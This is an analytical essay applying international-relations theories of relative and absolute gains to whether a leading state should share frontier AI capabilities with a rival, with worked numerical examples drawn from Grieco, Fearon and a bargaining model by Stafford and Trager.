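# Relative gains and the sharing of frontier AI between rival states

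## What sharing frontier AI means, and what states count as a gain

In international relations, a relative gain is what a state gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets. Scholars have disagreed since the late 1970s about how often worry over relative gains keeps states out of deals that would benefit both. The disagreement bears on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A state that leads in AI could share some of its capability with a rival, and both might benefit, but the rival might benefit more.

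In an invented case, a leading state can make a transfer to a lagging one that is worth 3 units to the leader and 8 to the laggard. The leader's 3 might consist of fewer accidents with the laggard's AI systems, plus some payment. The laggard's 8 is the value of AI that it would otherwise have to build itself or do without. If the leader considers only its own gain, it should accept, since 3 is better than nothing. Why might it still decline?

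The leader's 3 could also include some safety from attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) suggest that a state might strike first if it came to believe, even wrongly, that its rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, counts technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make waiting more attractive than attacking. A leader can therefore have self-interested reasons to share, so the refusal to do so needs explaining.

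### What a leader can hand over

Capability sharing is the deliberate transfer of models, methods, chips or know-how to another state that improves that state's AI. It excludes theft and leaks, which can transfer the same things without a decision to offer them. Some forms of sharing are much easier for the leading state to reverse than others.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without further help from its developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of models whose developers publish the weights, states that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by training the model further or by the way they write their prompts. A private handover to one government would reach fewer people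 but would be hardly easier to reverse. The leader could ask the laggard to delete the file but would have to take its word that no copy remained.

A leader can also let a rival use a model while keeping the weights at home. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman likens a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. A leader can end access more easily than any other form of transfer, just as a restaurant can turn a customer away. Edelman reports that European governments worry about this because their companies depend on American models and Washington could cut them off. But the laggard keeps whatever it made while it had access, including software, research results and model answers on which it could train a model of its own.

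Training methods are the procedures for preparing data, running the training and tuning the resulting model. Once a rival's engineers understand a method, the leader cannot withdraw it. Methods may also stay useful longer than weights, because a good method can improve several generations of a rival's models, while a set of weights is a single model that newer ones soon overtake.

A rival government would have little reason to return chips if the leader demanded them back, but the leader still controls future shipments, repairs and software support. This gives it some leverage, because chips age and AI developers keep needing more of them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, judges that American limits on chip exports are slowing Chinese developers in the near term, but also pushing China to build its own supply chain. A cut-off does not affect the models that a laggard has already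 trained on the chips it bought.

Staff expertise is the practical knowledge of people who have run large training projects, much of it never written down. A leading state can call its engineers home, but the people they taught keep what they learned.

A leader that shares only safety research may still strengthen a rival. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers such sharing by the AISIs, the state institutes that test advanced models, and finds it hard to draw a boundary around safety research. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers often need special techniques to bring it out, and those techniques would also help somebody who wanted to use the ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that a shared test can give a rival a clear measure to improve against. It rates joint work on the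 infrastructure for running tests as less risky than sharing the test methods themselves. It also discusses a jointly owned computing centre for safety research, modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN or the International Space Station. Access to such a centre would be easier to withdraw than a gift of chips, since the partners could agree to shut a member out, but a rival could still use its share of the computing for strategic ends. The paper describes the general danger as cooperation that "differentially advances a rival's capabilities", which is the worry about relative gains in the vocabulary of AI policy.

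### Absolute and relative gains

An absolute gain is what a state gets from a deal, whatever others get. According to The Open University's *China and the USA*, a state that pursues absolute gains measures its own gains and losses independently of anybody else's. In the invented transfer, the leader's absolute gain is 3, and its relative gain is 3 minus the other state's 8, or −5.

Both figures depend on the starting point from which gains are counted. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, argued that a state should measure its gains against what it expects to happen without a deal. A state may dislike an alliance that will benefit its partner far more, and still be wise to join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. With AI, if the laggard would have built the capability itself within a few months, the transfer saves it only those months, and 8 is too high. If the laggard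 would otherwise have deployed a system so unreliable that it harmed the leader too, 3 may be too low.

States can also compare their capabilities either by difference or by ratio. Suppose the leader has 100 units of capability before the deal and the laggard has 80, and afterwards they have 103 and 88. The leader's margin has shrunk from 20 units to 15. If they had split the same total gain of 11 evenly, the margin would have stayed at 20, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the laggard's would still have fallen from 1.25 to about 1.23. A leader that cares about ratios will therefore object to some deals that a leader that cares about differences would consider fair.

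Some political scientists think the distinction between absolute and relative gains is confused. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that draws on the work of R. Harrison Wagner, argues that whenever states bargain over how to divide something, all gains are relative, because a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line along their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, and the post argues that the goodwill that followed does not change that division.

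This is persuasive for a border but less so for AI. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and both states can have fewer accidents at the same time. But military standing between two rivals works like a border, because one can rise only if the other falls. Much of the argument over sharing AI is therefore about how much of the laggard's 8 would become military standing and how much would stay in its hospitals and factories.

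### Anarchy and the two fears

Scholars of international relations use the word "anarchy" to mean that states have no authority above them, not that there is disorder. Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. If a government breaks an agreement on AI, it faces only the consequences that other governments choose to impose, whereas a company that breaks a licensing contract may be taken to court.

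One fear that follows is that the laggard will cheat. It might promise to use a shared model only for medicine and then pass it to its army, or take the weights and never pay. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the 2024 post's version, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5, when they could have lost 1 by cooperating.

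Repeating the game raises the stakes, since over three rounds steady defection gives each player a total penalty of 15, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The higher stakes alone do not sustain cooperation, because players who know which round is the last have reason to defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. If neither player knows when the game will end, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both cooperating.

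The other fear is that the partner will keep its word and still gain more. A laggard might pay on time, confine the model to medicine and admit every inspector, yet gain 8 while the leader gains 3. Its workers would be healthier and its treasury richer, and it could spend the extra money as it liked, including on weapons. Inspectors can confirm that the laggard has kept its promises, but they can't reduce its gain, so a leader with this fear could turn down a partner it trusted completely.

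### How the dispute began

The second fear entered modern theory chiefly through Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding work of neorealism. Neorealists hold that states without a common ruler put security first and so watch their position relative to other states. Waltz argued that when insecure states see a chance of mutual gain, they have to ask who will gain more, not just whether both will gain, because the state that gains more may use its extra gain to harm the other.

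In the 1980s, scholars who became known as neoliberal institutionalists, among them Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, replied to Waltz. They agreed with him that states are the main actors, that states act in their own interest, and that nobody can enforce agreements from above. But they argued that self-interested states can still cooperate if they deal with one another repeatedly and if monitoring and institutions deter cheating. Keohane set out in *After Hegemony* (1984) to show that "Realism's pessimism about welfare-increasing cooperation is exaggerated".

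Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, quoted that line and objected that the institutionalists had misread realism. They had addressed the fear that partners will cheat but had left out the fear that partners will gain more. Grieco argued that a state's basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state will therefore stay out of an arrangement, or leave one, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large. Grieco expressed this as a formula in which a coefficient, k, represents how much a state minds each unit of the gap between its partners' gains and its own. Grieco also held that the international conflicts of the 1970s had largely supported realism.

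In 1993 David Baldwin collected the main papers in *Neorealism and Neoliberalism: The Contemporary Debate*, including Grieco's essay, those of the institutionalists, and newer work by Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell, who had begun to ask when relative gains matter. Two years later, in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) took the main lesson of the exchange to be that the importance of relative gains depends on conditions such as the number of major states and whether military technology favours attack or defence. Powell had gone further, arguing that how much a state minds its rival's gains is a result of how threatened it is, so theorists should explain it rather than assume it. The 2024 post takes the same view. That seems right, and it makes the dispute more tractable, because analysts can look for the conditions in AI that raise or lower the threat.

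The United States leads in AI today, and China is behind. In the discussion at Brookings, Edelman says the American lead is three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. Chan objects to calling the competition a race, because American companies are trying to build human-level general AI while Chinese policy is mostly about using AI across the economy.

If a deal is worth 3 units to the United States and 8 to China, there are three views on whether the United States should accept it. Some say it should refuse, because the extra 5 units would give China more power later and nobody can make China keep its promises. Others say it should accept, because 3 units are worth having and repeated dealings, inspection and well-designed institutions can make both sides keep to the deal. A third group says the answer depends mainly on whether China could turn what it receives into usable force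 and on how many other states are competing.

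## The case for refusing to share

A government that receives AI may still have it after its intentions change. Suppose China's leaders sincerely plan to use an American model only in hospitals. They may later change their minds, or successors with other plans may replace them, and China would still have the model. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argued that uncertainty about a partner's future intentions can prevent cooperation even when neither side means any harm today.

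Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that anarchy also means nobody will protect a state from attack, which makes some mistakes much worse than others. A leader that wrongly refuses the invented transfer loses 3 units, but one that wrongly accepts it may later face a stronger enemy, and a state that loses a war may get no chance to correct its policy. Suppose the transfer adds one percentage point to the chance of a defeat in which the leader would lose 400 units. The expected loss is 4 units, more than the gain of 3, even though the laggard would very probably have stayed peaceful.

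Much depends on where that one percentage point comes from. Neorealists tend to treat the possibility of war as reason enough for caution, because no government can know what another will want in ten years. But a government that considers only whether war is possible will refuse nearly every deal with a rival, while one that considers how likely war is, and how much the transfer would change the odds, will refuse some deals and accept others.

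The argument does not require the leading state to be aggressive. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because they try not to lose ground but do not necessarily want the widest possible lead. Such a state could accept a deal that gave each side 5 units.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the argument as a formula for U, the value that a state places on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the sensitivity coefficient. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain, as institutionalists assume. In the invented transfer, V is 3 and W is 8, so the deal's value to the leading state is U = 3 − k(8 − 3) = 3 − 5k. If k is 0.2, the state values the deal at 2 and accepts. If k is 0.6, the value is 0 and the state is indifferent. Above 0.6, it refuses, even though it would gain 3 units by accepting.

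When the partner gains more, a state refuses to share if k, the weight it puts on the gap between the two gains, is greater than V / (W − V), where V is its own gain and W is its partner's. The size of the deal therefore makes no difference if the proportions stay the same. Doubling the gains from 3 and 8 to 6 and 16 gives U = 6 − 10k, and the leader still refuses if k is above 0.6. The leader is much more willing to share when the gains are closer to equal. If it can trim the transfer so that the laggard gets 4 instead of 8, while its own gain stays at 3, it refuses only if k is above 3, which means that it minds each unit of the gap more than three times as much as it values a unit of its own gain.

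Grieco also disagreed with the institutionalists about how long an arrangement should last. They expect durable arrangements to encourage cooperation, because repeated dealings deter cheating. Grieco argued that a state worried about its partner gaining more may prefer an arrangement it can leave once the partner starts to pull ahead. By this reasoning, a state that leads in AI would sooner let a rival use a model on the leader's own computers, where it can end access, than hand over the weights.

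### What raises and lowers k

*Partners and rivals* (Tucker, 1991) lists the conditions under which Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to a partner's larger gains, to be high. It is higher if the partner is a long-term adversary, the deal concerns security more than economics, or the state's own relative power has been declining. It is also higher if the partner can readily turn its gains into new capabilities in the same field, or can carry capabilities and influence over into other fields.

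Most of these conditions hold for American sharing with China. The two states are rivals, and frontier AI is general-purpose by definition, so a gain in one field is likely to carry over into others. Whether a deal concerns security depends on what the leader shares. A model that can find weaknesses in computer networks bears on security far more than a method for catching errors in medical advice does. Whether the lead is growing or shrinking matters as well as its size. A leader whose lead has shrunk from eighteen months to six will probably mind a further loss more than one whose lead has grown to six.

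A state's sensitivity to gaps between its partner's gains and its own, k, is lower when the two are long-standing allies, share an enemy or are dealing with a purely economic matter. In 1988 Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies. On that view, Washington should hesitate slightly even before giving a model to Britain. Lieshout points out that Grieco's 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*, made an exception for allies who face a clear and immediate threat.

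Grieco's main test of the theory, in the same book, examines how the United States and the European Community carried out six codes on non-tariff trade barriers from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. The Community cooperated well on customs valuation, where it was content with its share of the gains, but resisted deeper cooperation on government procurement, technical standards and subsidies, where it expected the Americans to gain more. If allies behave like this over trade, rivals should be warier still over AI. But the Community might have held out simply to get better terms, in which case its resistance is little evidence that it feared the Americans would gain more.

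Grieco's list leaves out the size of the gap in power between the partners, which both Lieshout and Tucker considered important. Lieshout argued that sensitivity to relative gains falls as this gap widens. A much stronger state feels little threat from its partner's progress, and the weaker one is reluctant to provoke it. As the two approach equality, either may see even a small gain by the other as a threat. A state that starts sharing from a comfortable lead therefore becomes less willing to continue with each transfer that narrows the gap.

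Tucker reached a similar conclusion about near-equals with a model of joint work on advanced technology. In the model, x is the weaker partner's capability divided by the stronger's. The stronger partner's net payoff is bx − ae<sup>x</sup>, where b stands for the benefits of working together and a for the stronger partner's sensitivity to losing position. As the weaker partner improves, the benefits rise steadily, but the harm from losing position rises at an increasing rate. The payoff is therefore low with a very weak partner, highest with a moderately weaker one, and lower again near equality. It peaks where x equals the natural logarithm of b/a. If b is twice a, the stronger state does best with a partner at 69 per cent of its own level. If b is one and a half times a, the best partner is at about 41 per cent.

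Tucker compared this model with two Franco-German aircraft projects. France and West Germany built the Alpha Jet, a light training and attack aircraft, when French industry was moderately ahead. By the time of the European fighter project in the 1980s, German industry had nearly caught up, and France left the project. These cases suggest that it is hard to share a valuable technology with a close follower, and China may be only months behind the United States in AI. But two projects between allies are weak evidence of how the United States would treat China.

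### Gains that compound

John Matthews argued in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996) that relative gains matter most when they are cumulative, that is, when gaining more in one round helps a state gain more in the next. Sharing frontier AI could produce gains of this kind, because developers can use today's models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A state that is behind might therefore use a shared model to build a better one.

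Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* analyses a similar problem with territory. In the model, two states bargain over land in successive periods. The land each state holds in one period determines its chances in a war in the next, so a state that gives up land now will have to bargain from a weaker position later. A leader that shares AI may be in the same situation if the laggard uses what it receives to drive a harder bargain next time.

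In the invented transfer, the leader's gain of 3 consists of fewer accidents and some payment, while the laggard's gain of 8 is AI capability. Suppose the laggard uses that capability in research, and its gain grows by half with each generation of models. After three generations the laggard's gain is 27 and the leader's is still 3. The gap has grown from 5 to 24, so even a mild concern about relative gains is enough to make a leader that looks three generations ahead refuse the deal. It now refuses if its k is above 0.125, rather than above 0.6.

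The result changes if the leader's gain compounds too. If the leader had received 3 units of capability that grew at the same rate, it would have about 10 after three generations and would again refuse only above 0.6. Compounding is therefore an argument against a transfer only if the laggard's gain grows faster than the leader's.

Sharing training methods could let the laggard overtake the leader, because better methods can speed up all of the laggard's later work. Suppose that after a deal the leader has 103 units of capability and the laggard has 88, and that the leader's capability grows by 50 per cent in each generation. If a borrowed method lets the laggard grow by 60 per cent, the laggard will be ahead after three generations, with about 360 units to the leader's 348. If the deal had instead raised the laggard's capability once without changing its growth rate, the leader would have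 stayed ahead.

Gains in AI can also fade. If newer models soon overtake a shared one, the lagging state gets little lasting benefit from it unless it has meanwhile used the model to build something better. The concern that gains will accumulate is therefore a stronger reason to withhold methods and expertise than to withhold a finished model that does one narrow job.

### Why the laggard may refuse too

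Under Grieco's formula, the laggard values the hypothetical transfer at 8 + 5k, so it should always accept. That can change if the leader attaches a condition, such as requiring the laggard to stop training its own frontier models. Suppose that closing its programme reduces the laggard's gain by 6 units, to 2, and that losing a competitor raises the leader's gain by 6, to 9. The laggard now values the deal at 2 − 7k, so it refuses if k is above about 0.29, even though accepting would still leave it better off in absolute terms.

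A laggard might refuse access to the leader's models, even if they were better than anything it could build for several years, because accepting could keep it in second place. It would depend on the leader for each new generation, and the leader could withhold the next one in a crisis. Meanwhile, the laggard's engineers would move to other work, and it would lose the experience it needed to start building its own models again.

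Lieshout cites the political scientist Duncan Snidal's view that the smaller state in any pair worries more about relative gains, and that the larger may have to offer it more than an equal share. The leader may therefore have to accept something like a 3 to 8 split in the laggard's favour to get the laggard to agree at all.

### Criticism of the formula

Grieco's formula assumes that a state dislikes its partner gaining more, so it predicts that the state will turn down unequal deals without explaining the dislike. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers a model that explains it. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* adds that realists are unclear about why absolute gains must turn into relative ones, or what this would look like in practice. The post also objects that realists explain the problem by the lack of a dominant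 power to enforce agreements. If that lack is constant, it cannot explain why states cooperate in some cases and refuse in others.

Grieco can answer the last point, since the conditions that raise and lower k vary even if anarchy does not. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, he called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

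Realists can also explain k by what a state will later have to spend because of a rival's gain. Suppose the laggard spends a quarter of its 8 units on weapons and the leader has to spend as much to keep up. The leader's gain of 3 shrinks to 1. If the laggard spends half, the leader ends up with −1 and should refuse to share even if it cares only about its own gain. Economists study such choices with "guns-versus-butter" models, in which countries divide their resources between arms and other uses. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, a working paper from the CESifo research network, applies one to a technology leader and a laggard. In the model, whether each country wants a transfer depends on the nature of the technology and the initial gap between the two.

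This defends the worry well, but it abandons part of Grieco's claim. If k only reflects the cost of keeping up with a rival's weapons, a leader has no reason to mind a gain that the rival cannot turn into force.

Lieshout accepted that states may care about gaps in gains but found that Grieco's formula contradicts his rule that a state stays out whenever it expects its partner to gain more. In Lieshout's example, a state expects 25 units from a deal, its partner expects 60, and k, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should join. Grieco introduced k to show why cooperation is hard, yet at modest values of k a state following the formula would join deals that break the rule. Grieco's 1990 book reworded the rule so that states stay out if the gap will "substantially" favour their partners. The new wording fits the formula better, but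 it no longer supports refusing every deal in which the partner gains more.

Lieshout proposed replacing the formula with a weighted average of a state's own gain and the difference between the two gains. Leaving aside the terms for time and probability, this is λV + (1 − λ)(V − W), where λ ranges from 0, for a state that cares only about the difference, to 1, for a state that cares only about its own gain. For the invented transfer the average is 8λ − 5, so the leader refuses if λ is below 0.625. This threshold corresponds to a k of 0.6 in Grieco's version, because k equals (1 − λ)/λ. The two formulas therefore lead to the same decision on any deal, except that Lieshout's can also describe a state that cares only about the difference.

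Lieshout's stronger objection is that a deal should be compared with what would happen without it, whereas Grieco asked only whether the deal's value is above zero. Suppose that if the United States refuses, China will build most of the capability itself and gain 6, and accidents with its less reliable system will cost the United States 2. Refusing is then worth −2 − 8k to the United States, while the deal is still worth 3 − 5k, which is better at every value of k. With a k of 1, for example, refusing is worth −10 and accepting −2, so the United States should accept the deal even though its value is below zero. Lieshout compared such a choice to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather swerve and lose than crash.

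A realist could reply that the leader seldom knows what the laggard would achieve alone, and that even a year's delay may matter a lot if AI gains compound. That is reasonable if the laggard needs the leader's help, but if it is already close to building the capability itself, the leader will lose its 3 units by refusing and delay the laggard very little.

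## The case for sharing: how leader and laggard can both come out ahead

A leader that refuses a mutually beneficial deal denies a gain to itself as well as to the laggard. Neoliberal institutionalists think that when states miss such gains, it is usually because they fear cheating, which repeated dealings can deter. Under tit-for-tat, the strategy at the centre of Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

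Even a harsher strategy, in which one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, requires little patience from the players. In the prisoner's dilemma with losses of 0, 1, 5 and 10, a player who cheats on a cooperating partner loses 0 instead of 1 in that round. If the partner never cooperates again, the cheat loses 5 instead of 1 in each later round. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only for a player who values each round less than a fifth as much as the one before it.

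Governments are seldom that impatient, but they do have to detect cheating. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states create international institutions partly to do this. Institutions collect information about what members are doing, define what counts as a breach, and tie several issues together so that a cheat has more to lose. A leader in AI could use the same methods, passing on improvements twice a year instead of all at once and stopping if inspectors found the laggard's army using them.

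Institutionalists do not claim that this always works. Keohane and Martin concluded only that institutions matter sometimes, and that scholars should find out when. But they considered relative gains a "muddled question". Keohane had already objected in 1993 that Grieco's evidence from the trade codes showed very little sign that either side feared military threats or economic extortion.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

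States have to agree on terms before they can worry about cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled the two stages together and found that when states expect to deal with each other far into the future, agreements are easier to enforce but can take longer to reach.

In the enforcement stage, a state that cheats gains until the other side notices, and then the deal collapses for good. Let V be what a state gets each year from keeping the deal, a what it would get each year while cheating undetected, and c what it loses each year once the deal has collapsed. If r is its yearly discount rate and L is the number of years the other side needs to detect cheating and respond, the state keeps its word when

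rL ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − V)]

Suppose the hypothetical transfer recurs every year, giving 3 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, with a at 16 and c at 2 for both. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the laggard keeps the deal even if the leader would need 8 years to detect cheating. The leader keeps the deal only if the laggard would detect cheating within about 3.3 years. With an even split of 5.5 each, the limit for both would be about 5.4 years. Uneven deals are harder to enforce even between states that care nothing about relative gains, because the state that gains less also has less to lose if the deal collapses. Here that is the leader, which might cheat by holding back improvements it had promised.

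In the bargaining stage, each state holds out for its preferred version of the deal, and both go without a deal until one gives way. Suppose the leader demands 8 and offers the laggard 3, while the laggard insists on the original terms. If neither gives way at once, the average delay in Fearon's model is 5 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 10 years at 5 per cent. States that care more about the future wait longer because they value the better version more and mind the delay less. Fearon adds that the model allows only two possible deals, and that states able to offer compromises may settle sooner.

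Fearon thinks this account explains the early Cold War better than a simple story about cheating does. Monitoring mattered in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it expected them to spy. Once the two governments could count missiles by satellite, they negotiated seriously and argued mainly over which missiles to count and who would back down. But even before satellites, some American leaders preferred to wait. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American government that expects chip controls to hold China back has the same reason to postpone a deal on AI.

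Cases like these may understate the fear of cheating, since governments that expect to be cheated seldom start serious negotiations. Still, Fearon's argument implies a trade-off in designing a deal on AI. States should settle more quickly over access to one model, which will soon lose its value, than over a permanent arrangement for sharing methods, but the permanent arrangement gives each side more to lose by cheating.

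Retaliation must also remain possible. Fearon argues that worry over relative gains can block a deal that would make one state so much stronger that the other could no longer punish it, because tit-for-tat would then fail. The states could avoid this by dividing the gains in a way that preserved the balance between them, and Fearon objects that realists have not explained why states couldn't do this. Grieco replied that real states do sometimes receive unequal gains.

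### A bargain that keeps the gap constant

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal on AI that would preserve the balance between leader and laggard. The laggard stops its own research, and in return the leader shares older discoveries as fast as it makes new ones. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons. The paper is still a preliminary draft, and its page on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website lists no journal version.

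In the model, two states accumulate discoveries, each of which builds on the one before. The gap is the number of discoveries by which the leader starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and an accident costs both states λ, whichever state caused it.

Each discovery by the leading state has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the race. Neither state knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.

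At the end of each period, the leader can share as many of its extra discoveries as it likes. The laggard can use them without causing accidents because the leader has already tested them. Sharing can mean training the laggard's scientists, explaining how to operate a system safely, or not imposing export controls.

A discovery that only one state has is worth α to that state in every later period. Once both have it, it is worth α/2 to each. If α is 0.9, a leader that shares one discovery loses 0.45 per period and the laggard gains 0.45. Because this loss reduces the leader's own payoff, Grieco's k is not needed to explain why the leader hesitates to share. A leader that cares only about its own payoff will share only if the deal brings it something worth more than it loses.

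The state that reaches transformative AI first gains τ in every later period, and the other state loses κ. Both states discount the future by a factor δ per period, so if δ is 0.95, a gain in the next period is worth 95 per cent of the same gain now.

If neither state responds to what the other has done, they race. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. The leader does not share when it reaches transformative AI. If the leader misses a transfer or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently.

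Sharing a discovery only moves value from one state to the other, so the joint gain has to come from other effects. The laggard no longer spends resources rediscovering what the leader already knows, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems. The leader also becomes certain to reach transformative AI first.

Sharing technology keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays credible. If the leader paid in cash instead, its lead would grow until the threat no longer worried it. Sharing can therefore work in some cases where payment cannot.

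### How large the gap can be

Stafford and Trager find that a race is easiest to avoid when the laggard is far behind, but only if α, the value of an ordinary discovery, is low enough. The laggard then either gives up by itself or accepts the bargain, which they call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect.

When discoveries are more valuable, a laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is, because catching up on old discoveries is worthwhile even if it cannot win. A leader that is far ahead has little fear of losing and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. In such cases, the states can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks" effect. This effect requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them leads to transformative AI, an intermediate value of α, and high stakes in the final race.

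In the paper's example, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, the expected accident cost λφ is 0.25, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. At a gap of 1 the laggard refuses the bargain, at 2 both states accept, and at 3 or more the leader refuses. The payoffs below, which follow from the model's rules and these values, are discounted totals of future gains and losses, in units of the cost of one period's research. They exclude income from discoveries the states already have. The leader's payoffs are calculated just after it makes a discovery, when it owes the laggard a transfer.

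| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: keep the bargain / race | Leader: share / withhold and race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 / 1.7 | 26.8 / 23.7 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 / −4.7 | 26.8 / 26.0 | Both accept |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 / −8.2 | 26.8 / 27.3 | Leader refuses |

The laggard gets the same payoff from the bargain however large the gap is, since it receives discoveries at the same rate and is certain to lose the final race. Its payoff from racing falls as the gap widens, because it becomes less likely to win. The leader gets 5 more per period from winning than from losing, or 95 more in total, so when the gap is small it will share to remove even a modest risk of defeat.

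A leader so far ahead that it can't lose has less reason to share. By withholding the discovery it owes, it avoids a loss of about 8.6. Withholding does little to protect the rest of its lead, because a racing laggard would find the old discoveries about as fast as the leader would have shared them. The leader would lose about 2.7 from the laggard's accidents, and another 3.7 because the laggard would learn slightly faster by racing than under the bargain, which excludes the leader's final discovery. The leader still comes out about 2.2 ahead by refusing.

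These results are sensitive to α, the value of an ordinary discovery. If α is below about 0.33 and everything else stays the same, a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research even without a deal. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would race, but the leader is willing to share at any gap. Above about 1.03, there is no gap at which both states would accept a deal. The example's value of 0.9 is not far below that limit. Frontier AI may well be above it, since companies already earn large sums from models that are far from transformative.

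Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduce κ, the harm from losing the race, from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the bargain at every gap but the leader always refuses, because that harm is no longer large enough to justify giving up discoveries. This is contrary to the intuition that rivals share most easily when little is at stake, although it depends on the laggard being close enough to be dangerous.

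### What the laggard gives up

The bargain in the example leaves the laggard slightly worse off than if nothing more happened. The discoveries it receives are worth about 35.0, but it expects to lose 34.5 from coming second and 2.8 from the leader's accidents. It accepts because racing from two discoveries behind would be worse.

The leader gains far more from the deal than the laggard does. Measured from the start of a period and compared with a race at a gap of 2, the deal is worth about 12.3 to the leader and 2.2 to the laggard. The laggard therefore has reason to worry about relative gains, whereas in the invented transfer the leader did, because the laggard gained more. If the laggard also minded the difference in gains as Grieco describes, it would refuse the deal at any k above about 0.22.

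A κ of 4 per period may also understate the harm of losing a race to transformative AI. Stafford and Trager write that the winner might come to dominate other states. If κ is 10, the laggard refuses at a gap of 2, and both states accept only at gaps of 3 and 4. At a gap of 3, the laggard expects to lose about 54 under the bargain and 56 in a race. The bargain is therefore still possible when losing is worse, but it requires a larger gap.

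A government with those prospects would probably look for a third option, such as sabotaging or attacking the leader's laboratories. The paper excludes both from its model and leaves them for later work. Its explanation of why the laggard would keep the bargain is therefore weakest in the highest-stakes cases.

The leader could also offer a share of the final prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes this for races where the winner takes nearly everything, to reduce the incentive to deploy first. But the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model can enforce the bargain only by threatening to race, and that threat disappears once the leader has won. The laggard would have to rely on a promise it could no longer enforce, much as Waltz warned.

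### Counting discoveries and detecting cheats

To keep the gap constant, the states must agree on what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager leave this question out of their model but suggest two practical rules. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or the states could list particular milestones and disclose them on a schedule. A date is easier to agree on than a list, but it keeps the gap constant in months rather than in capability. If progress speeds up, a six-month lead will contain more discoveries.

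The size of the gap is as hard to establish as the size of a transfer. Edelman's figures for the American lead over China range from three to eighteen months. At 0.4 discoveries per period, a gap of 2 represents five periods of research. If a period is a month, a three-month lead is a gap of about 1, at which the laggard refuses the bargain, and an eighteen-month lead is a gap of about 7, at which the leader refuses it. The example therefore doesn't show whether the two countries could make such a bargain today.

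Even if both states agreed on the gap in months, there would be some doubt about what that figure meant. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a laggard six months behind, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the laggard's present level from how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. These can differ if the laggard progresses faster or slower than the leader did. The second measure matters more for the bargain because the laggard's threat to race depends on how soon it could catch up.

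AI agreements are harder to verify than nuclear ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of fissile material, while AI capabilities offer nothing comparable. The IAEA comparison in Stafford and Trager's title therefore fits the exchange, in which states get help with one technology for giving up another, better than it fits the methods for verifying that exchange.

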